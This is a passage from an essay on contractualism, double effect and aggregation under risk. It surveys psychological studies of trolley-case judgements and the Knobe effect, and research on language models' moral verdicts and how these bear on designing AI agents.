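Contractualists disagree about which objections to compare. *Ex ante* contractualism compares people's prospects before the outcome is known, while *ex post* contractualism compares how people actually fare. In the water case, each resident gains 2 and has an expected loss of 1, so nobody has an ex ante objection to the mineral. But if a resident dies, the ex post objection to the mineral has a strength of 1,000,000, while the strongest objection to banning it has a strength of only 2.

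In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks we may choose the riskier vaccine, although about 1,000 children will probably die, because it gives every child better prospects. If we knew *which* 1,000 children it would fail to protect, those children would have a decisive objection to using it.

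The ex post view seems too strict about ordinary life. Almost any road, medicine or building project will eventually kill someone if enough people use it, and the benefit to each of the others may be small. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as worth taking seriously but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. One could reply that we should compare whole ways of life. A ban on everything that might kill someone would leave people without transport or medicine, which is a much greater burden than weaker teeth. This reply would permit roads and hospitals, but perhaps not the mineral.

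*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the implications of the ex ante view are so hard to accept that contractualists should take an ex post approach. Suppose, for example, that a city picks one resident in a million at random and kills that person for medical research that slightly benefits everyone. Each resident's prospects are as good as with the mineral. Frick replies that a policy carried out in stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the city has drawn a name, it has to kill someone who can object, whereas the water program never has to act against a known victim.

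This reply makes a great deal depend on what the agent knows. Suppose that only people with a rare gene have a fatal reaction to the mineral. If nobody tests for the gene, everyone appears to face the same tiny risk and nobody objects. Testing would identify the victims and give them a strong objection, so a company that wanted to use the mineral would have a reason not to test. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections only by *objective* risk, not by risk that merely reflects our ignorance. Someone who already has the gene then has an undiscounted objection, even if nobody knows who they are. If the reaction depends on a genuinely random event in the body, the discount is legitimate. The company would no longer have that reason to avoid testing, but a program may be unable to tell which kind of risk it is dealing with.

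The ex ante view can also favour one person over many. Suppose a city can either save one patient from certain death or protect a million people who each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. The view favours the patient, who has the strongest individual claim, even though about 1,000 others would then die. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) describes this general conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks ex ante contractualism captures many of our intuitions about such cases, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

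Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This seems more realistic than counting only one, since a person can suffer from living in danger even if nothing happens. It still requires judging how much a death counts against a million small risks and benefits.

If someone does die, the city may owe the family compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a justified risk are owed reasonable compensation. The mineral improved the dead resident's prospects, so by ex ante standards the resident had no complaint. A designer who uses the ex ante view to decide what an agent is permitted to do may therefore need another principle for compensation.

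### Can many small losses outweigh a large one?

In Scanlon's best-known case about numbers, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to go, and his injuries won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon holds that they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection comparable to his.

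Most people agree that Jones should be rescued, but a complete ban on adding up losses is harder to accept. It would require us to save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis, since no single paralysis is as bad as a death. Scanlon tentatively suggested in 1998 that a somewhat smaller harm might still be serious enough to count against a larger one. That would allow the paralyses to matter without letting the viewers' combined losses outweigh Jones's, but it requires deciding which harms are close enough in seriousness.

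Risk makes the case harder. Suppose the station had asked a million viewers beforehand to choose a policy, when each had a one-in-a-million chance of being the person trapped. Many might choose to finish the match, since people take small risks of serious injury for minor pleasures. An ex ante contractualist who looked only at that first choice would leave Jones where he is. Frick's requirement to justify every stage gives the better answer, because the rescuers know that Jones is the one in pain when they have to decide.

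Scanlon also needed to explain, without adding lives together, why a rescuer should save two strangers rather than one. If the rescuer can save either Ali or Bea but not both, their claims are equal. Suppose that saving Bea would also save Carl. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, Carl can object that his presence has made no difference, as though his life didn't count. Ali's life has already counted, because it balances Bea's. Scanlon concludes that Carl's claim breaks the tie.

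Critics suspect that this still adds people's claims together. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, stresses that Scanlon's theory rules out any appeal to the combined claims of different people. Yet Carl's claim is no stronger than Ali's, and it makes a difference only when it is considered together with Bea's. The objection seems right if the theory allows only comparisons between pairs of individuals. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that he was under no illusion that he had solved the problem.

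In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning defends saving the greater number in another way, starting from the idea that people with something at stake have a claim to a say in the decision. If Ali, Bea and Carl each voted to live, Bea and Carl would win without anyone adding up what they stood to lose. But voting isn't enough on its own, because a million viewers could outvote Jones too, so what people have at stake must also limit what they can decide.

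### Programs that look back from possible futures

Kolker and colleagues wrote a program based on *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. To follow it, one imagines each way an action could turn out and judges whether the choice would still seem justified after that outcome. Someone who gives up an apple for a coin toss that could win a free holiday can defend the choice even after losing, because the chance was worth taking.

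The program compares each possible outcome of one action with each possible outcome of another. An outcome is open to attack if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did it violate a moral principle that the other outcome didn't?
2. Was the chosen action more likely to violate that principle than the alternative?

The program picks an action if none of its outcomes is open to attack. If no such action exists, it picks the one whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

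Kolker and colleagues tested this on an automated library that could recommend a useful book to a student by using other students' borrowing records without their consent. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing a test from 30% to 54%, with a 5% chance that the other students would find out. The program recommended the book when passing was worth 1 and discovery −1, but not when discovery was worth −5, because the expected value of recommending it then fell to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for not recommending it. A rule against misusing data also blocked the recommendation. The researchers note that double effect would forbid it too, since the misuse is the means of helping the student.

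In the water case, a program that applied only the researchers' "do no harm" principle would leave the water alone. Adding the mineral is more likely to cause harm than not adding it, so every outcome with a death would be open to attack. The same would be true if the risk were one in a trillion, so whenever a harmless option exists, the program in effect applies the absolute ban that the researchers reject. With the values above, adding a utilitarian principle would reverse the verdict, because the program could then attack the decision to leave the water alone. The procedure shows which principle supports which choice, but the designer still has to decide how much risk each principle allows.

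The researchers identify a related problem with ranking some goods as immeasurably more important than others, as their program allows. Goods in the higher class take priority however unlikely they are. An agent might give up a lifetime of free daily apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. If the water program ranked lives above teeth in this way, no improvement in teeth could justify any increase in the risk of death.

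Other work deals with uncertain beliefs. In 2020, Michael Giancola and colleagues, including Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, studied ethical reasoning under uncertainty using the 2009 emergency landing of an airliner on the Hudson River. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) then described an agent that receives conflicting reports from other agents, weighs them by likelihood and recommends an action using a version of double effect. This would help if two sensors disagreed about whether anyone was in a building, but it wouldn't settle how large a chance of killing someone is acceptable. According to *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), combining sophisticated ethical theories with learning systems in a single architecture is still an open challenge.

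### Automated driving

Self-driving cars rarely face a choice between certain deaths. Ethics Alarms' *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017) quotes the cognitive scientist Iyad Rahwan's observation that every complex manoeuvre implicitly trades off risks to different people. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely, or leave more room and move nearer to an oncoming driver. The invented risks below are in deaths per billion passes:

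| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 3 | 2 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |
| Largest risk to one person | 3 | 2 |

If we judge each pass separately, ex ante contractualism favours the wide pass, because it reduces the largest individual risk. But people cycle and drive many times. If everyone did both equally often, close passes would give every person a lower risk over the year, and nobody could object to them based on their own prospects. People who only cycle could still object. The verdict therefore depends on how often each person cycles and drives, which a car's cameras can't detect.

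Under double effect, either death would be a side effect, so the choice again depends on proportionality and on whether the car has done enough to reduce the harm. It could usually wait behind the cyclist until the road was clear, which would delay its passengers by only a few seconds and give it time to check what it has detected. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that how much uncertainty a machine may act on, and what it may sacrifice to reduce that uncertainty, are ethical questions. A car that slows down for every ambiguous shadow may be safer for pedestrians but more likely to be hit from behind.

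### One model in many copies

A company that runs a million copies of a model is in the same position as the water program. Each copy may correctly calculate that its own choice has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, while the company should expect one death. Risks to the same person also add up. Someone who followed advice with a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 70 years would have about a 2.5% chance of dying from it. Scanlon's test handles repetition well in principle, because it assesses general permissions rather than single acts. A developer would have to apply double effect to the whole deployment policy to get the same benefit.

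Copies of a model may also fail together. Compare a million independent risks with a one-in-a-million chance that a shared flaw will kill everyone who relies on the model:

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one death | about 63% | 1 in a million |
| Deaths if the flaw appears | not applicable | 1 million |

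Ex ante contractualism and a proportionality condition based on expected deaths treat the two cases alike. A rule that forbids policies that will probably kill someone would rule out the independent failures and permit the shared flaw, which seems backwards. If failures are independent, the first death may also lead to an investigation while most users are still safe. A shared flaw might give no such warning, so a developer has good reason to test for it before deployment and to avoid making every copy act at once.

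## Do people and language models judge by these distinctions?

Philosophers have mostly tested double effect, triple effect and contractualism against their own verdicts on invented cases, and many programmers then checked their programs against the same verdicts. Psychologists have since put the cases to thousands of other people. Their results also bear on language models, because developers train models on what people write and which answers people prefer. A model may therefore pick up the distinctions ordinary people draw, including some that philosophers would find hard to defend.

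### Four trolley cases on a website

Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 people judged moral dilemmas on a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues analysed their verdicts on four cases in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). They compared only each person's first verdict, so that one case would not influence the verdict on another.

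Two of the cases were Footbridge and a version of Bystander in which a passenger turns the train. The other two were versions of Loop. In one, the train hits a heavy man on the side track and slows down, which gives the five time to escape. In the other, the man is standing in front of a heavy object that slows the train, so hitting him does not help save the five.

| Case | The one person's death | People who called the action permissible |
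|---|---|---|
| Bystander | side effect | 89% |
| Loop, with a heavy object behind the man | side effect | 72% |
| Loop, with the man as the heavy object | means | 56% |
| Footbridge | means | 11% |

Double effect predicts this order but not the sizes of the gaps. The last two cases are 45 percentage points apart, although the death is a means in both. Hauser and colleagues note that Footbridge also involves physical contact and a new threat to the victim. Bystander and the first version of Loop are 17 points apart, although the death is a side effect in both. That gap is slightly larger than the 16 points between the two versions of Loop, which the researchers designed to isolate double effect.

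Most people also permitted using the man to slow the train, which ordinary double effect forbids. They may agree with Kamm, but to find out, researchers would have to ask them about the harder push in Extra Push, which she condemns.

The results varied little with age, sex, religion or education. But about 84% of the people who judged the first pair of cases were American, so the study provides much less evidence about people in other countries.

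When people judged both versions of Loop in one session, only 5.8% gave the two different verdicts. The researchers later contacted people who had judged only one version, and whose verdict fitted double effect, to ask about the other version. An average of 20 weeks had passed since the first judgement. Of the 207 who replied, 33% distinguished the two cases as double effect does. Perhaps people who judge the cases together want to look consistent, or perhaps they see, as Thomson did, that so small a difference in the layout can't matter much. A developer who wants a model to judge as people do would have to decide which of these judgements to copy.

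Most people also could not adequately explain their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues asked those who had permitted turning the train but forbidden the shove to justify the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named *any* factual difference between the cases and treated it as the reason. After they set aside blank answers and those that added facts to the story, only 30% of the remaining 330 were sufficient, though the figure was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy. For the two versions of Loop, 3 out of 23 were sufficient. Asking people for their moral rules is therefore a poor way to discover what guides their verdicts.

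### Hands, poles and trapdoors

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, looked for distinctions that people draw across many different stories. Their 332 participants rated harmful choices from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, and the two stories in a pair differed in only one respect. In one story, a lever drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a runaway boxcar. In its partner, the lever diverts the boxcar and also happens to drop a man onto the side track. The table shows how much lower people rated the first option in each comparison:

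| Comparison | Boxcar stories | Range over six pairs | Explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm or allowing it | 0.70 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% |
| Harm as a means or as a side effect | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% |
| Harm with or without physical contact | 1.07 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% |

In the boxcar stories, whether the man was pushed by hand or dropped with a lever affected people's judgments about twice as much as whether he was used as a means or killed as a side effect. People could usually explain why they thought causing harm was worse than allowing it, but rarely why they distinguished means from side effects. Some denied any moral difference, and others said they must have clicked the wrong button.

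Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, conclude that people's judgments about Footbridge depend on "personal force" rather than contact, meaning that the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. They showed each participant, recruited in public places in New York and Boston, one of four versions of the case. The agent pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor from beside him, or opens it from a distance. People rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from beside the man. Using a pole instead of hands made no significant difference, and neither did distance.

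They then tested 366 people on a second set of cases and found no significant difference between the two versions of Loop. They think Hauser and colleagues got a different result because they called the man a "heavy object" only in the version where his body slowed the train. This is plausible, since calling someone an object could make anyone uneasy about using him.

Only one case in this second set got clearly lower ratings. In it, the agent has to reach a switch at the far end of a narrow footbridge and shoves a man out of the way, and the man falls to his death. When the agent merely ran into the man and knocked him off, people were as lenient as they were about Loop. Greene and colleagues classify the shove as harm used as a means. They concede that, strictly speaking, the agent needs to get past the man but doesn't need him to be harmed, and that someone could say the same about Footbridge.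 They therefore had to take a position on the problem of closeness before they could label their cases.

A larger set of stories gave a different result. When Greene and colleagues sorted 19 of the stories from the 2006 study by both factors, the average ratings were:

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 | 1.61 |

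Here people did distinguish means from side effects when nobody pushed anyone, but the difference was less than half as large. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, reached a similar conclusion after combining 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. When different people judged the two kinds of harm, the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations. For yes-or-no verdicts, the odds of permitting a side effect were about five times the odds of permitting a means, so if half of a group would permit a harm as a means, about 83% would permit it as a side effect. Feltz and May nonetheless call the overall difference small, and found that its size depended mainly on personal contact. Some earlier studies had found no difference, especially where the agent didn't touch the victim.

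These findings are awkward for philosophers who defend double effect by appealing to intuitions about cases. The intuitions are strongest when the killer pushes the victim, yet it seems trivial whether the killer pushes with a pole or opens a trapdoor. A defender can still appeal to the smaller difference in judgments that remains without pushing, which is real but would not persuade many doubters.

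The smaller difference applies to software, because a program doesn't use muscular force. It is less clear how people would judge a robot arm that pushed someone, since its motors supply the force.

Greene and colleagues also asked people what would probably happen if someone tried the plan in real life. Those who expected it to turn out worse than in the story rated it as less acceptable, even though the researchers had asked everyone to suspend disbelief. Some of the resistance to Footbridge may therefore come from a sensible doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. An agent that learned from such verdicts might give too little weight to the moral reason against the plan and refuse only when the plan seemed likely to fail.

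### The Knobe effect

People seem to distinguish means from side effects before they judge right and wrong. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinction affects how people represent an action in nonmoral terms, and gave evidence that this representation affects their moral judgement. If the influence went only in that direction, an observer could first work out what an agent intended and then apply double effect.

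Moral judgments also influence judgments about intention. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about the chairman of a company who approves a new programme to make money. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people (82%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe told others the same story, except that the programme would *help* the environment. Only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although his aim and his indifference were the same. Philosophers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

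In many later studies, people were also more willing to say that an agent *knew* about a side effect if the effect broke a norm. Disapproval can therefore distort people's judgements of foresight as well as intention.

The asymmetry may partly reflect how people use words. Someone who says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may mean only that he did it knowingly and should have cared. Foot would say he merely foresaw the harm. But this doesn't make the answer any more useful for applying double effect, which depends on distinguishing intended harm from merely foreseen harm.

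This is a practical problem for anyone who asks people to review an agent's actions. The software agent that restarts a server for an update also stops a colleague's program. If the colleague loses a day's work, reviewers may say that the agent stopped the program intentionally. If the program was faulty and had been corrupting files, they may call the result a lucky accident, even though the agent's plan was the same. If the reviewers then forbid the first restart under double effect as an intended harm, their reasoning is circular, since they called it intended partly because of the harm.

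A better question would be whether the agent would still have restarted the server if the colleague's program hadn't been running. The answer is the same in both versions, although, as Kamm's party example showed, it doesn't always identify an intention.

### When the agent is a robot

All the agents in these experiments were human. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked whether people hold a robot to the same standard. In their story, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting the rails in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. The four will die unless the repairman or robot switches the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

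People expected the robot to switch the train more than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. This should worry designers whose agents do nothing whenever every option breaks a rule, because people may excuse a human for freezing but not a machine.

The experiment doesn't show that people want robots to ignore double effect. The miner's death is a side effect, as in Bystander, so the doctrine also permits flipping the switch. A robot that shoved a miner in front of the train would be a better test. Blame is also different from permissibility. Someone could agree with Thomson's earlier view that a passer-by may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, and still think that a safety robot has a duty to act.

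Other evidence suggests that people distrust agents who are too ready to sacrifice someone, which makes sense because such an agent might sacrifice them. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments*, compared people who refuse to sacrifice one person for the greater good with people who accept it. Across five studies, participants preferred the refusers as partners, thought them more moral and trusted them more in games played for money.

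Contractualism could explain this reaction, since people need to be able to rely on one another, but the results don't favour it in particular. Double effect and a simple rule against killing also rule out the shove, and nobody in the experiments had to compare objections to principles. The 2026 study of social robots is more relevant to machines. It found that people see contractualist agents as more reliable. Both studies measure whether people trust an agent, and an agent can earn trust by saying the right things.

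### Verdicts from language models

Testing whether a language model uses double effect requires pairs of stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues (2024) generated such stories in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They used 50 scenarios and varied whether the harm was avoidable and whether the agent acted or let it happen. GPT-4, Claude 2 and human participants all rated a harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means. Because the stories were new, the models couldn't simply repeat famous verdicts about trolleys. However, both models date from 2023 and are now several generations old.

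Newer studies use newer models but mostly vary things other than these distinctions. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families 640 choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the models' reasons as consequentialist if they concerned outcomes, such as saving more lives, or deontological if they concerned duties, rights or fairness.

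About 53% of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before choosing, compared with about 61% when they chose first and explained themselves afterwards. They also chose the larger group more often when they reasoned first. The order of the instructions therefore changed both their choices and their justifications, which is another reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of its motives.

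The labels are also easy to misread. The deontological reasons include protecting the vulnerable, choosing at random and obeying the law, but none is about using a person as a means, and the car doesn't use anyone as a means in any of the 640 cases. A model could therefore get a high deontological score even if it gave no weight to the fact that the shove in Footbridge uses a person as a means.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how easily a change of context changes a model's moral judgment. They gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, dilemmas in which the agent can break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers then altered each story in up to three ways, by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule,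 describing the victims' suffering vividly, and replacing strangers with the agent's family.

Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that followed the rules more strictly at first changed about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefit usually had the largest effect, which is odd because the benefit was already implicit in the story, and none of the three theories makes permissibility depend on whether the narrator mentions it.

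The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted in the same direction as the models, but by different amounts:

| Change to the story | Average shift among people towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Strangers become family | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Explicit benefit | 8.3 points |

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always react as people did to the changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with survey respondents on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to vivid suffering and explicit benefits were closer to people's than those of several models that agreed with respondents more often. A developer who tested only the original stories could therefore approve a model that departs from people's judgements when the same choice is described differently.

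Naming a single emotion can change how a language model judges an action. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to thousands of situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings of the action, and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive of the seven models, shifted by more than a point on a seven-point scale in each direction, while those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. On a second set of stories, the added emotion reversed up to 20% of the comparisons between reasonable and unreasonable claims. People showed no such systematic shifts.

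Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse made actions *more* acceptable to the models. This is worrying if one model reviews another's plans. An agent that described each harm as regrettable might get a more lenient review, even though remorse doesn't turn a means into a side effect.

### How fine-tuning strengthens the Knobe effect

No study described here trained a model on contractualist judgements. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* changed models' verdicts by changing their instructions. The paper also offers a useful way to think about ordinary training, as a source of precedents. Developers supply cases with judgements attached, and the model learns to give the judgement that fits the most similar case. If training works this way, the model will also learn the mistakes of whoever made the judgements.

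The Knobe effect, people's tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, may be an example. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave several small models 80 stories about agents who don't care about a side effect. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent caused the side effect. In an earlier human study with 20 of these stories, people's ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a gap of 3.15.

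The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a program for predicting text into an assistant. The gaps were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning increased the gap in every model, and the largest model ended up with almost twice the human gap. The models may not have started out neutral, though, because a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may give middling numbers whatever the question is, which would put its averages close together. But people use the fine-tuned versions, and all of those judged intentions partly by results. The models in this table are small and old by current standards, so someone should repeat the test on the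 models that companies now use to review agents.

Raimondi and colleagues could also remove the effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and when they replaced the activity at one layer of the fine-tuned model with activity from the original version, the gap fell to between 0 and 0.03. They conclude that the bias is located in a few middle and late layers. That seems too strong, because the activity at any layer carries the results of all the layers before it, so the replacement also undid the effects of fine-tuning on every earlier layer. After the replacement, Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%, although its score on a test of general knowledge rose.

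### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Parts of it resemble the three theories, though it doesn't adopt any of them as a test. It holds Claude to a higher standard for harms Claude causes directly than for harms that occur through someone else's free choice. Its example is that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

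This distinction differs from the one in double effect. If Claude controlled the switch in Bystander and a robot arm in Footbridge, it would cause both deaths directly, because no other person's choice comes between its action and the harm. Quinn's "direct agency" also differs, because it depends on whether the plan involves the victim.

Under the constitution, Claude should also weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible a harm would be, and whether the person affected has consented. Applying the proportionality condition requires much of the same information. Elsewhere, the constitution suggests asking what policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in a similar situation. Like contractualism, this approach considers general principles instead of single acts, but it doesn't include Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject them.

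In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, told agents to keep side effects small, prefer reversible changes, and warn users about significant side effects they might not expect. But engineers use the term "side effect" more broadly than philosophers do, to mean any change beyond the result the user asked for. If an agent deletes someone's photos to make room for a download, an engineer would call the loss a side effect, but a philosopher would call the deletion a means, because the download depends on it.

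The engineering rule is often safer because it requires the agent to be careful with the photos without anyone having to establish what it intends. But it gives no special protection to people used as a means to a goal. A user who wants to frighten a rival into resigning might ask an agent to send threatening messages. The rival's fear is part of what the user asked for, so a rule about side effects doesn't cover it. The developer needs a separate rule about harm to third parties.

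### From verdicts to conduct

A model whose answers always matched people's would still not be a reliable guide to what is permissible. It would rate a killer who uses a pole as worse than one who opens a trapdoor, and label side effects intentional because they are bad. Popular agreement can be evidence about moral questions, particularly when people keep the same view after hearing the arguments, but most of these experiments record quick answers to short stories.

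What people judge to be right may also differ from what they do, and Hauser and colleagues say explicitly that they studied only the judgments. With language models, the gap may be wider, because the model that answers a question is only part of the agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, manages its memory and runs its tools. Two agents could use the same model and give the same verdict on Footbridge but behave differently because only one harness requires the agent to get permission before acting.

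Stories also give the model much of the information it needs to judge an action, including who will die, how certain that is and what the alternatives are. An agent cleaning up a disk has to discover for itself that a folder with an uninformative name holds the only copy of a colleague's thesis. If it never looks, it can delete the thesis without considering means and side effects, even if it would have answered a question about them well.

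Researchers could test an agent's conduct by giving it the same job in two simulated offices. In the first, the job needs more disk space, and the agent can get it only by deleting a colleague's files. In the second, the job requires restarting the disk, which will erase the same files, but it doesn't need the space. In both offices, the job would have to be equally valuable, and the agent would have to know in advance that the files will be lost. An agent that follows double effect should be more reluctant in the first office. One that refuses in both may simply be protecting files, and one that goes ahead in both may only be trying to finish the job. The researchers could then describe both offices to the same model as stories and check whether its verdicts match what it did.
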